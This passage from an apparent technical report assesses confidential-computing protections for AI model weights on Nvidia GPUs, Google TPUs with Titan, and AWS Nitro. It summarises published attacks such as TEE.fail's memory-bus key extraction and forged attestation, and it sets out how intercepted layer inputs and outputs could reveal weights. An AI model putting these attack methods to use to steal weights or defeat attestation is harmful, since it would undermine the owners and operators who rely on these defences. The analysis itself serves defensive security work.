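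| Verification services and key broker | Enters | Decide whether to release the key |

A cloud provider can remain in the trusted base because it often supplies the virtual machine's start-up firmware. CENSUS found that Google offered a signed copy of this firmware and a tool for checking its measurement, but not the source code. A customer could confirm which firmware had started but would have to reverse engineer it to learn what it did. The later boot stages were more open. CENSUS built an image from a public Ubuntu release, calculated one of its expected measurements in advance, and got an exact match.

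The guest's kernel driver needs a separate check because the GPU's report doesn't cover it. CENSUS recommends including the driver in the processor's attestation, for example by measuring the whole file system. Otherwise a malicious driver could undermine the SPDM session and expose its keys.

Customers must also place more trust in Intel. CENSUS reports that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a TDX machine's attestation key, so it could sign a false report with a valid certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but customers could not detect it from the signature alone. Customers also depend on Intel's verification service. CENSUS found a bug in the service during its tests, apparently an honest mistake, and concluded that customers should compare the service's answer with the original report.

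Cohere's *Security Model* defines the trusted base for its hosted AI service, Model Vault Encrypted. The trusted base includes the processor's and GPU's hardware and firmware, Intel's verification service, the system that builds the virtual machine image, and the containers that run in the virtual machine. It excludes Cohere itself, the cloud provider, the orchestration software and the load balancer. Cohere designed the service to keep customers' prompts secret from Cohere, and the same boundary would keep weights from the infrastructure provider. Cohere publishes much of the code in the trusted base but acknowledges that some of the vendors' and cloud platform's low-level firmware is closed-source.

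### The IBM and Ohio State experiments

The most detailed public test of Nvidia's confidential mode is the H100 study by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They passed one GPU to a confidential virtual machine and examined the boundary from the position of a malicious host.

The first test examined the H100's firewall. A program read the entire 16 MB address range that exposes the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. Each scan took 4,194,304 reads.

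| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |

The firewall hides nearly everything from the host, but nobody outside Nvidia can say whether the 1,042 fields still visible are harmless. Some have to stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which of them a host could change. The researchers asked Nvidia what these fields do and why the host needs them.

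They then traced six paths by which data crosses the bus:

| Path | What the host could learn or change | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | When and how the driver uses the GSP; possibly the order of commands | Encrypt the queues' metadata |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Rough size of a transfer, from its duration | Make durations constant or add noise |
| Memory fault reports | When a fault occurs | None; low risk |
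| Unified virtual memory | Positions and completion signals in SEC2's queue | Encrypt them |
| Memory wiping | The wiping commands; possibly the completion signals | Protect the channel better |
| CUDA | Unknown | None |

The command path leaked the most, through the same plaintext headers that could let a host reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers decoded the driver's calls using the 1,588 command types in Nvidia's development kit. Each header records how many pieces a command takes up, and for commands of more than one piece, the researchers could use that number to identify the type, and so what the command does, with high accuracy.

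None of these leaks revealed any model weights, but they would help an attacker follow what the virtual machine is doing and might help with a more elaborate attack.

The CUDA path matters most for the weights, but the study could not assess it because CUDA's libraries are closed source. The researchers replaced the OpenSSL library that CUDA uses for encryption and saw CUDA fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. This is consistent with CUDA encrypting the weights as it should, but they could not check whether it protects everything it sends, such as GPU program arguments or its command queues. They described what CUDA ought to protect and called their account "reasoned speculation".

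The paper doesn't include a response from Nvidia to these findings or say whether the researchers' report prompted the separate keys for memory wiping in newer drivers.

### TEE.fail and attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which undermines GPU attestation by attacking the server's memory modules rather than the GPU itself.

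The attack exploits the way TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory. A cipher can produce different output each time it encrypts the same data if it mixes in a counter, but the processor then has to store a counter for every block. Yang, Sonji and Jog explain in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that TDX avoids this storage by using a mode without counters, which lets it protect all of a server's memory. The same data at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory bus can see when a value repeats, and the attack used such patterns to recover secret keys.

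In the TEE.fail attack, the attacker puts a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, and also needs control of the host's kernel. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but TEE.fail used cheap off-the-shelf parts. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newest confidential virtual machines use, and on AMD processors with a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software.

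The stolen keys included some that fully updated processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can pass off an ordinary virtual machine as a confidential one. The GPU's own report doesn't reveal the deception, because it contains no information about who controls the driver. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the team could run AI workloads with no protection while appearing to use Nvidia's confidential computing. A key broker that accepted the false attestation would send the decryption key to a machine whose memory the attacker can read, giving the attacker access to the weights.

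SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD had published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, attributes the weakness to a trade-off in which chip designers accepted less resistance to physical attack in exchange for low overhead and terabytes of protected memory. It describes today's confidential cloud services as, in effect, joint products of the chip vendor and the cloud operator.

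A model owner who uses these services therefore still has to trust the operator to guard the building. Nvidia's system depends on processors that don't meet RAND's condition for SL4, that the trusted execution environment resist physical attack. The broker can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to listed machines in known data centres, which makes a key stolen from another server useless, but this doesn't help if the thief works in one of those data centres.

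Attackers don't always need physical access, since they could use the software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors to deceive a key broker in the same way.

Yang and colleagues explain that Nvidia leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted because the connections inside the package are too small for an attacker to tap easily. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with ordinary memory chips outside the GPU's package, encrypts its memory traffic in confidential mode, according to NVIDIA (2025).

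### Protecting several GPUs at once

The original confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. An 80 GB H100 can hold at most 160 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so the largest models need a mode that covers several GPUs.

| Mode | GPUs in one protected domain | PCIe traffic | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
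| Multi-GPU, Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In protected-PCIe mode, one confidential virtual machine gets eight Hopper GPUs and the four switch chips that connect them. The GPUs exchange unencrypted data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Gu and colleagues cite an Nvidia presentation that attributes the lack of encryption to performance. An attacker who tapped the links or took over a switch chip could read that traffic.

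During inference, GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results, but software that loads a model onto one GPU and copies parts of it to the others would also send weights. Intermediate results can be revealing too. If an observer saw both the inputs and the outputs of a layer that computes y = Wx, with n numbers in each input, then n independent pairs would determine the matrix:

W = YX⁻¹

The columns of X are the inputs, and the columns of Y are the outputs. A layer with 8,192 inputs would need 8,192 input-output pairs, which a busy server produces quickly. In practice, the links carry only some of these values, and rounding and other calculations come between the inputs and outputs, so recovering a whole model this way would be much harder than the formula suggests.

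NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 list another weakness of protected-PCIe mode. It can't replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running, so an attacker could collect a large amount of data encrypted with the same key. To get new keys, the operator has to restart the virtual machine and reload the model. Confidential mode also excludes direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory. That removes the network card's route to the weights, but when a model is spread over several servers, its traffic has to go through the virtual machine, which must encrypt it separately.

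Blackwell adds encryption for NVLink traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the HGX B200 and B300 encrypt this traffic among up to eight GPUs. The August 2025 software release supported only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, so operators with Blackwell hardware also need to check the software version. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same encrypted links in a system with TDX.

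Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protected domain to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing at that scale. Such a rack could hold a far larger model than eight GPUs can, without sending any of it over an unencrypted link. But this description comes from Nvidia's launch, and we can't tell from the H100 experiments whether the newer firmware has the same leaks.

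### TDISP and direct access to private memory

The staging buffer slows transfers and makes software responsible for encrypting each piece of data. Gu and colleagues warn that developers can easily miss something, and several of the leaks they found involved older structures that Nvidia had not fully adapted. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard that would let a GPU read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly:

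1. The processor's trusted security manager authenticates the GPU through SPDM and obtains its measurements.
2. The virtual machine examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the device.
3. The processor and the GPU encrypt the PCIe link in hardware.
4. The IOMMU, under rules that the hypervisor can't override, lets the accepted GPU reach that virtual machine's private memory.

Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Neither was in use with Nvidia's GPUs when Gu and colleagues wrote. The notes for Nvidia's driver 590 still described staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, included only the first parts of the support, which encrypt the link and authenticate devices.

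TDISP would remove much of the software encryption that must now be correct, but the virtual machine would have to trust the GPU more. Malicious GPU firmware can already read what the driver sends it. With direct access to the virtual machine's private memory, it could also read whatever else the IOMMU let it reach, including the weights' decryption key if that were stored there.

### What it costs in speed

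Yang and colleagues found that on an H100 NVL with TDX, transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU peaked at about 3 GB/s. The CPU encrypts the data in software, which limited the transfers because it reached only 3.36 GB/s with the cipher Nvidia uses. At the peak transfer speed, filling an 80 GB GPU takes about 26 seconds. Once the data was in device memory, GPU programs ran almost as fast as usual, since they compute on plaintext. Each program took longer to start, and programs that let CUDA move data automatically between CPU and GPU memory slowed down drastically. The measurements were taken in a developer mode that keeps the performance counters on. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, so it is unsuitable for serving valuable weights.

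A server loads its weights once and then uses them for many requests, so inference slows less than these transfer speeds suggest. Nvidia tested a 397-billion-parameter model on its HGX B300 and claims that confidential mode reaches up to 98 percent of normal performance. But in its table of fourteen combinations of load and prompt length, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with an average of 3.9 percent, and only two combinations lost 2 percent or less. An operator would need about 104 servers to do the work of 100 at the average loss, and 108 at the worst.

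These are a vendor's measurements, on software that Nvidia had helped tune for confidential mode. The post says Nvidia also measured the delay before the first word of a response, but the table omits it. Even so, a loss of a few percent is small compared with the value of a leading model, and the slowdown is no longer a strong argument against using the technique on current hardware.

### AMD's support

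AMD's EPYC processors use SEV-SNP to create confidential virtual machines, which form one half of a protected domain. Many operators can pair these processors with Nvidia's GPUs, as the H100 study did. SEV-TIO will let such a virtual machine accept a trusted device.

AMD's MI455X supports SPDM, so it can identify itself and agree on keys. A confidential mode also needs protected device memory and encryption of everything that leaves the device, and it is unclear whether any AMD accelerator offers both. VentureBeat contrasts Nvidia's approach with AMD's Helios rack, which it says prioritizes open standards for connecting GPUs.

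A confidential virtual machine gives the weights little protection if the GPU has no confidential mode. The virtual machine has to place the weights unencrypted in shared memory for the GPU to fetch, and the host can read them there or, later, in device memory. A model owner who uses AMD accelerators should therefore count the host as part of the trusted base unless AMD documents a confidential mode for that chip and software release.

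### Weights on a customer's own machines

Confidential computing could also let a developer install a closed model in a customer's data centre. Today customers usually either send their data to the developer's service, which exposes the data, or run a model whose weights are public. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for a third option, with components from Canonical and Fortanix. The developer delivers encrypted weights, and a key-release service checks the customer's hardware and software before releasing the key that lets the protected virtual machine decrypt the weights. This design hides the weights from the customer and the customer's prompts from the developer.

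A related Nvidia design uses confidential containers, each of which runs in its own small, encrypted virtual machine. A program that escapes from the container is still inside that virtual machine, whereas one that escapes from an ordinary container reaches the host.

The key-release service lets the developer keep some control, because it can refuse the key the next time the model starts. CENSUS points out that refusing the key is impossible if the virtual machine stores its own key, sealed to its measurements. But the remote service must be reachable at every start, and it can't take back a key that a running virtual machine already has.

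The customer in this arrangement has every power of a rogue cloud operator and unlimited time alone with the server, which makes it the adversary best placed to use an attack like TEE.fail. The customer also controls the network, so the developer can't rely on an external device to limit how much data leaves. Any limit has to be in the attested software, where an attacker could bypass it by exploiting a flaw in the serving process. For a model whose theft would cause serious harm, the developer should keep physical control of the servers as well.

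## Google's TPU servers and the Titan chip

A confidential Nvidia server combines a GPU from Nvidia, a processor from Intel or AMD, and host software from whoever runs the data centre. When Google serves its Gemini models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), it designs or builds almost everything itself: the accelerator, the server board, the root of trust, the operating system, the scheduler that assigns work to machines, and the model server. Google can therefore check a machine starting with the first instruction it runs, without depending on another vendor's reference values, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Google's own account of the results.

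The root of trust is Titan, a small security chip that Google first designed in 2014. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, Google installs it in servers, network equipment and other devices, and it can protect a server's CPU, its management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. Titan is part of a larger set of security hardware called Titanium. Google extended Titanium to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

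### How Titan starts a machine

Titan sits between a processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's boot firmware. On a server, the CPU can't read that firmware until Titan has checked it:

1. When the power comes on, Titan holds the CPU in reset and runs code from its own boot ROM.
2. Titan tests its memory, including the ROM, for tampering.
3. The ROM verifies the signature on Titan's firmware and mixes the firmware's identity into the keys that Titan derives.
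4. The ROM loads the firmware.
5. The firmware verifies the signature on the CPU's boot firmware.
6. If the check succeeds, Titan opens the flash chip to the CPU and releases the CPU from reset.
7. The boot firmware starts the later stages. It can measure each one and send the measurements to Titan.

Titan repeats the signature check whenever someone updates the boot firmware. Google says this also gives some protection if a CPU's own microcode check is flawed, as it was in AMD's processors. That protection covers microcode delivered with the boot firmware, but probably not a patch that an attacker with administrator rights loads later.

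Google signs Titan's firmware with a key kept in an offline hardware security module. Several people must approve each use of the key, but Google doesn't say how many. Google also signs the firmware of the processor that Titan guards, so if that processor is a TPU, Google signs its boot firmware.

Google must also be able to recognise a genuine Titan chip. In the factory, each new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses, so the factory's equipment never holds the secret. A trusted Titan chip, called a Scribe, signs a record of the new chip's public key, and Google stores the record in a database. The Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so someone who stole the Scribe would not get the key.

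### Sealed credentials

Each machine in Google's fleet has a credential, which consists of a private key, the matching public key and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic. In a description of its boot process from May 2024, Google Cloud explains how it "seals" this credential, which means encrypting it so that Titan will decrypt it only on a machine that has booted particular software:

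1. Google's automation starts a software update and tells the credential service which versions the machine should run.
2. The credential service asks Titan for a sealing key that works only if the machine boots those versions.
3. The service compares the key's policy with the intended versions. If they match, it issues a new credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the machine stores the result on its disk.
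5. At each later boot, every layer measures the next one before starting it. Titan decrypts the credential only if all the measurements satisfy the policy.

Suppose researchers find a flaw in kernel A, and Google replaces it with kernel B. Google issues new credentials that require kernel B and revokes the old ones. A machine that still boots kernel A can't decrypt its new credential, so it receives no jobs or user data until it boots kernel B.

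The same mechanism would stop an employee who installed a kernel altered to copy weights. The machine might start, but it couldn't prove its identity to the servers that store the model. This assumes that those servers require the credential; Google doesn't describe how its TPU machines fetch weights. Like attestation, sealing doesn't protect against an intruder who exploits a bug in the approved kernel after it boots.

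An attacker with physical access could also tap the connection between Titan and the CPU to try to capture the credential after Titan decrypts it. Google counters this on newer machines with roots of trust inside the processor package. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* identifies Caliptra as the root of trust in this role and lists TPUs among the kinds of chip it serves, but does not name a TPU generation.

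### Keys that depend on the firmware version

Sealed credentials rely on Titan's own firmware, which can also have flaws. Google ties Titan's keys to the firmware's security version number so that an old signed release is useless to an attacker. Firmware with version X can obtain the keys for every version up to X, but not for later versions.

Google Cloud describes this rule without giving the function behind it. A chain of one-way functions would be enough. If N is the highest version the chip will ever support, F is a one-way function and K is a key, then:

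K_N = F(device secret)

K_v = F(K_{v+1}) for every lower version v

The hardware gives firmware version X the key K_X. The firmware can apply a one-way function F to K_X to get the key for version X − 1, apply F again to get the key for X − 2, and so on. It can't feasibly compute the key for version X + 1, because that would require inverting F.

Suppose version 3 of Titan's firmware has a serious flaw. Google releases version 4, issues each machine a new credential sealed with K₄, and revokes the old one sealed with K₃.

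| Titan firmware | Keys it can obtain | Old credential (revoked) | New credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | K₁, K₂ | Can't decrypt | Can't decrypt |
| Version 3, flawed | K₁ to K₃ | Decrypts | Can't decrypt |
| Version 4, repaired | K₁ to K₄ | Decrypts | Decrypts |

An attacker who reinstalls version 3 can exploit its flaw, but gets only a credential that other machines now refuse. Version 4 keeps access to K₃ so that a machine can still read whatever it sealed before the update, but the flawed firmware can also read any secret that Google forgets to reseal with K₄.

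The scheme fails if flawed firmware can reach the device secret, because anyone with that secret can compute every key. Researchers broke the version-bound attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors in a similar way, by extracting the seed. Titan derives the keys in hardware, which makes the secret harder to extract, but a hardware flaw could still expose it. Version numbers also wouldn't stop a thief who could sign Titan firmware, because the thief could write any number into the image.

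### The rest of the server

Google also designs its boards to avoid some weaknesses of ordinary servers. While the machine is on, its management controllers accept only the encrypted protocols TLS and ALTS, the latter Google's own. Many commercial controllers still offer IPMI. The boards have no debug ports, and a single working Titan chip can restore the firmware of the newest machines. Separate offload processors encrypt stored data and network traffic.

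Google draws the security boundary around the chip package and treats every cable, connector and circuit board outside it as untrusted. A TPU's high-bandwidth memory is inside the package. Google says data inside the package is encrypted too, but its description presents this as a general principle of Titanium, without confirming that it applies to weights in a TPU's memory. The only detail the description gives about links between accelerators is that some machine-learning infrastructure has "proprietary transport security mechanisms".

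### Software on a TPU host

A program for a TPU usually starts in an open-source framework. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists JAX, TorchTPU (which runs PyTorch programs on TPUs) and the serving engines vLLM and SGLang. The open-source compiler XLA turns the model into a program for the chip. Google distributes the next layer down, libtpu, as a compiled file without source code. The library finds the TPUs, loads programs onto them and moves data in and out, so the plaintext weights pass through it. Like CUDA, it runs inside the serving process.

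On older rented TPU machines, Google's own kernel driver exposes the chips as device files. Newer generations generally use VFIO, a standard part of Linux that lets an ordinary program control a PCIe device. The kernel then mainly sets up memory mappings and interrupts, and libtpu does much of what a GPU's kernel driver would do. This leaves less TPU-specific code in the kernel but more in libtpu, which is closed-source. The fuzzing studies of AMD's and Nvidia's drivers did not cover TPUs, and there is little public evidence about the quality of libtpu or the TPU's firmware.

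Who can change this software depends on how the TPU is used:

| | Rented virtual machine | Rented bare metal | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose model it runs | Customer's | Customer's | Google's |
| Who administers the system that runs the model server | Customer | Customer | Google, with no command-line access |
| What Google controls underneath | Hypervisor, host and firmware | Firmware and management controller | Everything |
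| Who checks the machine's boot measurements | Google | Google | Google |

A customer who rents a virtual machine can choose the kernel and the libtpu version but can't prevent Google's host from accessing the weights. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that Google's documentation rules out attaching TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

The eighth-generation TPU 8t and 8i will also be available as bare metal, according to IT Brief UK. To protect against anything an earlier customer left in the firmware, Google uses Titan to reject unsigned images, fully power-cycles the machine between customers and checks its measurements.

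Google runs only software that its build and review systems have authorised in its own fleet. An engineer would normally need a colleague's approval to add code that copies weights. It isn't clear whether Google's internal model servers use the same libtpu builds that customers receive.

### Private AI Compute

The best-documented TPU deployment is Private AI Compute, which Google introduced in November 2025. It sends requests that are too demanding for a phone to Gemini models in Google's data centres, and aims to hide the user's data even from Google's staff. A request takes the following path:

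1. The phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of a particular private key can read it. A Google service called Keystore holds that key.
2. A front-end server attests its software to Borg Prime, the central scheduler of Google's network. If the software is correct, Borg Prime gives the server a signed token that expires after a limited time.
3. Keystore decrypts for the front-end server only if the server presents such a token.
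4. The front-end server passes the request to an orchestration server, which chooses a TPU machine. The servers along the way authenticate each other through attestation.
5. The TPU machine runs the model. Another server filters the answer before it returns to the phone.

The services on ordinary processors use AMD's confidential virtual machines. The model server runs on what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform". Google describes the platform's privacy and security properties as "comparable to a typical TEE". Nobody can open a command line on these machines, even in an emergency, and they run only attested workloads. Titan anchors the attestation, which covers everything from the first changeable code to the operating system.

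"Comparable" protection may still differ in an important way. Google's description of the hardened platform suggests that the host's operating system can still reach the model's memory, and that the protection comes from keeping that system's contents fixed and keeping people out of it. If so, a flaw in the host kernel could expose the weights, whereas a working confidential virtual machine should protect them from the same flaw.

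### NCC Group's review

Google hired NCC Group, the firm that had reviewed Caliptra's firmware, to examine the system in 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, account for 100 person-days of work by ten consultants:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system, including the TPU platform | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between servers | 20 |
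| Front-end server, software log, outbound connections and the relay that hides users' addresses | 44 |
| Writing and reviewing the public report | 15 |

The TPU platform was one of several subjects in a 21-day architecture review. The detailed reviews didn't include its firmware, its operating system or libtpu. The scope also excluded AMD's confidential computing platform and the phone apps.

The reviewers reported eleven findings, of which three were medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, and the third concerned timing patterns that might reveal which user had sent a request. None of the eleven involved reading the TPU's memory, but little of the review covered the TPU platform, so this is weak evidence that the platform is free of such flaws.

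Some of the smaller observations matter more for weights. When a program crashes, the operating system can save a copy of its memory, called a core dump, which for a model server could contain weights. Google had turned core dumps off for the model server, but the reviewers found two settings that enabled a remote version, which Google said collected only metadata. The reviewers weren't allowed to use Google's internal tools, so they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed the programs and showed that no dump appeared.

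They also reviewed more than 370 connections that the front-end, orchestration and model servers are allowed to make to other Google services, but had time for only a light check of each. Google acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore these rules, so the rules guard against mistakes more than against an intruder who already runs code on the model server.

#### Google as a whole

Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had "robustly limited" the risk to user data, unless "Google, as a whole organization" decided to expose it. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to an altered front-end server that sends copies of users' data elsewhere. The reviewers considered this ability unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that processes plaintext could also build in a way to extract that plaintext.

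The reviewers consider a lone insider much less dangerous. An attacker would need to subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and Google manages each under procedures meant to stop any one employee from doing so. But neither Borg Prime nor Keystore is listed among the components the reviewers examined in detail, so this conclusion rests largely on Google's account of its procedures.

Google publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles users' requests. Outsiders can tell from these hashes that Google has released a new version, but not what the new version does. Only people with access to Google's internal systems can check whether the right software is running, and Google grants that access to auditors it chooses. Google said in November 2025 that it would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release and would keep commissioning audits.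 It doesn't appear to have published a later audit that covers the TPU platform in detail.

### What carries over to weights

Several of the controls that Private AI Compute uses to protect prompts and answers would also protect weights. Boot checks, the ban on command-line access, limits on crash dumps and blocks on outgoing data all apply to the model server, where the weights and the user's data share the same memory.

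Other Private AI Compute controls protect user data but do less for weights. The system deletes a prompt when the user's session ends, so an intruder can't reach past sessions, but the weights stay in memory for as long as the model server runs. A user's request also passes through only a few machines, and the relay that hides IP addresses makes it hard for an attacker to tell which ones. But every server for a given model holds all or part of the same weights, so an attacker can target the least secure server. Private AI Compute also doesn't cover the copies of the weights in storage and on training machines.

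A user who wants the weights can also send requests designed to exploit a bug in the model server. Anderson and colleagues checked how the front-end server handles untrusted input and were satisfied, but they didn't report a similar review of the model server's code.

Google's power as an organisation is not a problem for Gemini's weights, because Google owns them. Google needs to protect them from individual insiders, which is the system's main strength. But a company that rents TPUs for its own model depends on Google as an organisation, and on any government that could compel Google, without getting the particular setup that NCC Group reviewed.

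### Bringing in a second company

When Apple moved some of its AI services to Google's data centres, it used a system that combines Titan with Intel's confidential virtual machines and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, rather than TPUs (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Neither Apple nor Google says why the system doesn't use TPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must be attested by at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. Apple also treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted base, even though confidential computing is supposed to exclude them, and it built an open-source host stack with Google that outsiders can inspect.

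Google's later TPU 8tx system also relies on AMD. Presented on 9 November 2026, it has the same chip as the TPU 8t but replaces Google's Axion host processor with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. AMD calls the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The host verifies each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read protected memory directly, much as the TDISP standard provides. AMD says that weights stay encrypted in host memory and on the way to the TPU, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU is computing.

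If the TPU 8tx works as described, customers could remove Google's host software from the trusted base, which the hardened platform doesn't appear to allow. Google still designs the TPU and would presumably sign its firmware. Google's product page listed the system as "coming soon" in mid-November, and TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished.

Google also plans to let selected customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres. It says the technology will lower the risk there from people with physical access to the machines. But TEE.fail used such access to recover signing keys from software running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with DDR5 memory. Before putting valuable weights on a TPU 8tx in someone else's building, a model owner would need evidence that the system withstands that attack.

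## AWS's Nitro System and Trainium

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also designs its own accelerators, called Trainium, and the hardware that controls its servers, called the Nitro System. Google bars its staff from logging in to the TPU machines behind Private AI Compute, and AWS makes a similar promise for every modern server it rents out through EC2, its computing service, including those with Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs. AWS calls each rented virtual machine or whole server an instance.

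### Nitro cards and the hypervisor

Before Nitro, each EC2 host ran a privileged virtual machine called dom0 alongside customers' virtual machines. Dom0 gave attackers a lot of code to search for vulnerabilities. Xebia, a consultancy, describes it as a full Linux system that managed the disks and network devices and ran AWS's own services.

Nitro, launched in 2017, moves this work onto separate cards. Each card has an AWS-designed chip with its own firmware and connects to the main board over PCIe, as AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains. One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the server and is its only gateway to the systems that run EC2. Other cards handle and encrypt network traffic and storage, and they keep the keys in their own memory, where the main processors can't reach them.

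The cards are part of the trusted base because a card that decrypts a storage volume handles everything on it in plaintext, including any model weights, unless the model owner has encrypted them separately.

The main processor still runs a small hypervisor that divides up cores and memory and assigns devices. It has no shell, login, networking code or general-purpose file system, so an attacker who found a bug in it would have few tools to work with and no direct route to AWS's network. AWS's accounts conflict on whether the hypervisor includes device drivers. The description of Nitro's components rules out drivers for peripheral devices, but Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* lists device drivers among the things that make the hypervisor hard to verify.

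### How an accelerator instance starts

1. When the server powers on, the Nitro Security Chip on the main board holds the main processors and the BMC in reset.
2. The Nitro Controller starts from its boot ROM, then measures and verifies its early firmware. If the firmware has changed, the controller can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service.
3. The controller checks the boot firmware, the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware. It then tells the security chip to release the processors and the BMC.
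4. The main board boots from a read-only drive that the controller presents to it, which holds a signed copy of the hypervisor.
5. A customer requests an instance, and one of EC2's management services sends the controller an encrypted, authenticated command. Each service may issue only the commands its job requires, and AWS logs every one.
6. The controller passes a start command to the hypervisor, which sets aside cores and memory and gives the virtual machine its accelerators by passthrough.
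7. The virtual machine boots the customer's operating system, which loads the accelerator's kernel driver.

AWS claims to have proved mathematically that no network input can cause a memory-safety error in the controller code that interprets these commands. AWS's sources differ on which part is the root of trust. The description of Nitro's components names the controller, while Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, names the security chip. In the sequence above, the controller checks whether the firmware is acceptable and the chip enforces the result.

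The security chip keeps working after startup. It intercepts attempts to write to the board's firmware storage and can block traffic between the BMC and the main processor. A customer who rents a whole server therefore shouldn't be able to leave altered firmware for the next customer, the way Eclypsium did in its 2019 demonstration.

The customer controls the guest kernel, the accelerator's driver, the runtime library and the serving process. AWS controls everything underneath and can replace the hypervisor while the customer's virtual machine keeps running. AWS can therefore apply security fixes quickly to a server in use, but it can also change the code that protects a loaded model without the model owner's agreement.

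### The promise of no operator access

According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read an instance's memory, or read customer data on encrypted storage. In its overview of confidential computing, AWS extends this promise to data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

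This restriction makes some faults harder to diagnose. If AWS's engineers can't find the cause from outside, the customer can ask them to help reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. A model owner who requests this should use dummy weights, because the debugging machines are meant to give engineers access they don't have on production machines.

The promise is also part of the AWS Service Terms, and Wilson, an AWS vice president, calls it legally binding. If AWS breaks it, the customer has a legal claim, but a court can't ensure that every copy of a stolen model is deleted.

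### What NCC Group's review tested

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to review Nitro's architecture and published the result in May 2023. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists the seven claims that the firm examined:

- AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to a host.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on a host.
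- Employees have no mechanism for reading customer content on instance storage or encrypted volumes.
- Employees have no mechanism for reading encrypted network traffic.
- Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
- AWS always logs access to them.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can install code directly.

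NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would undermine these claims. This qualification matters because an architecture review can reveal a missing safeguard but can't establish that millions of lines of running code match the design. Another of its conclusions, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, begins "there is no indication that", which is weaker than a finding that something is impossible.

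The review also predates Trainium2 and Trainium3, and none of the seven claims mentions accelerator memory specifically. A model owner has to assume that the same design protects the newer servers.

The last claim covers a rogue employee but not a decision by the company. If AWS approved and signed a hypervisor that copied memory, the deployment service would install it. NCC Group later made the same point about Google.

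### How the promise differs from hardware exclusion

On an ordinary Nitro instance, AWS's hypervisor blocks outside access to the virtual machine's memory, and AWS promises that the hypervisor itself has no function for reading it. AMD explains that with SEV-SNP, the processor and the IOMMU check every access to a virtual machine's private memory, so even a malicious hypervisor can't read it.

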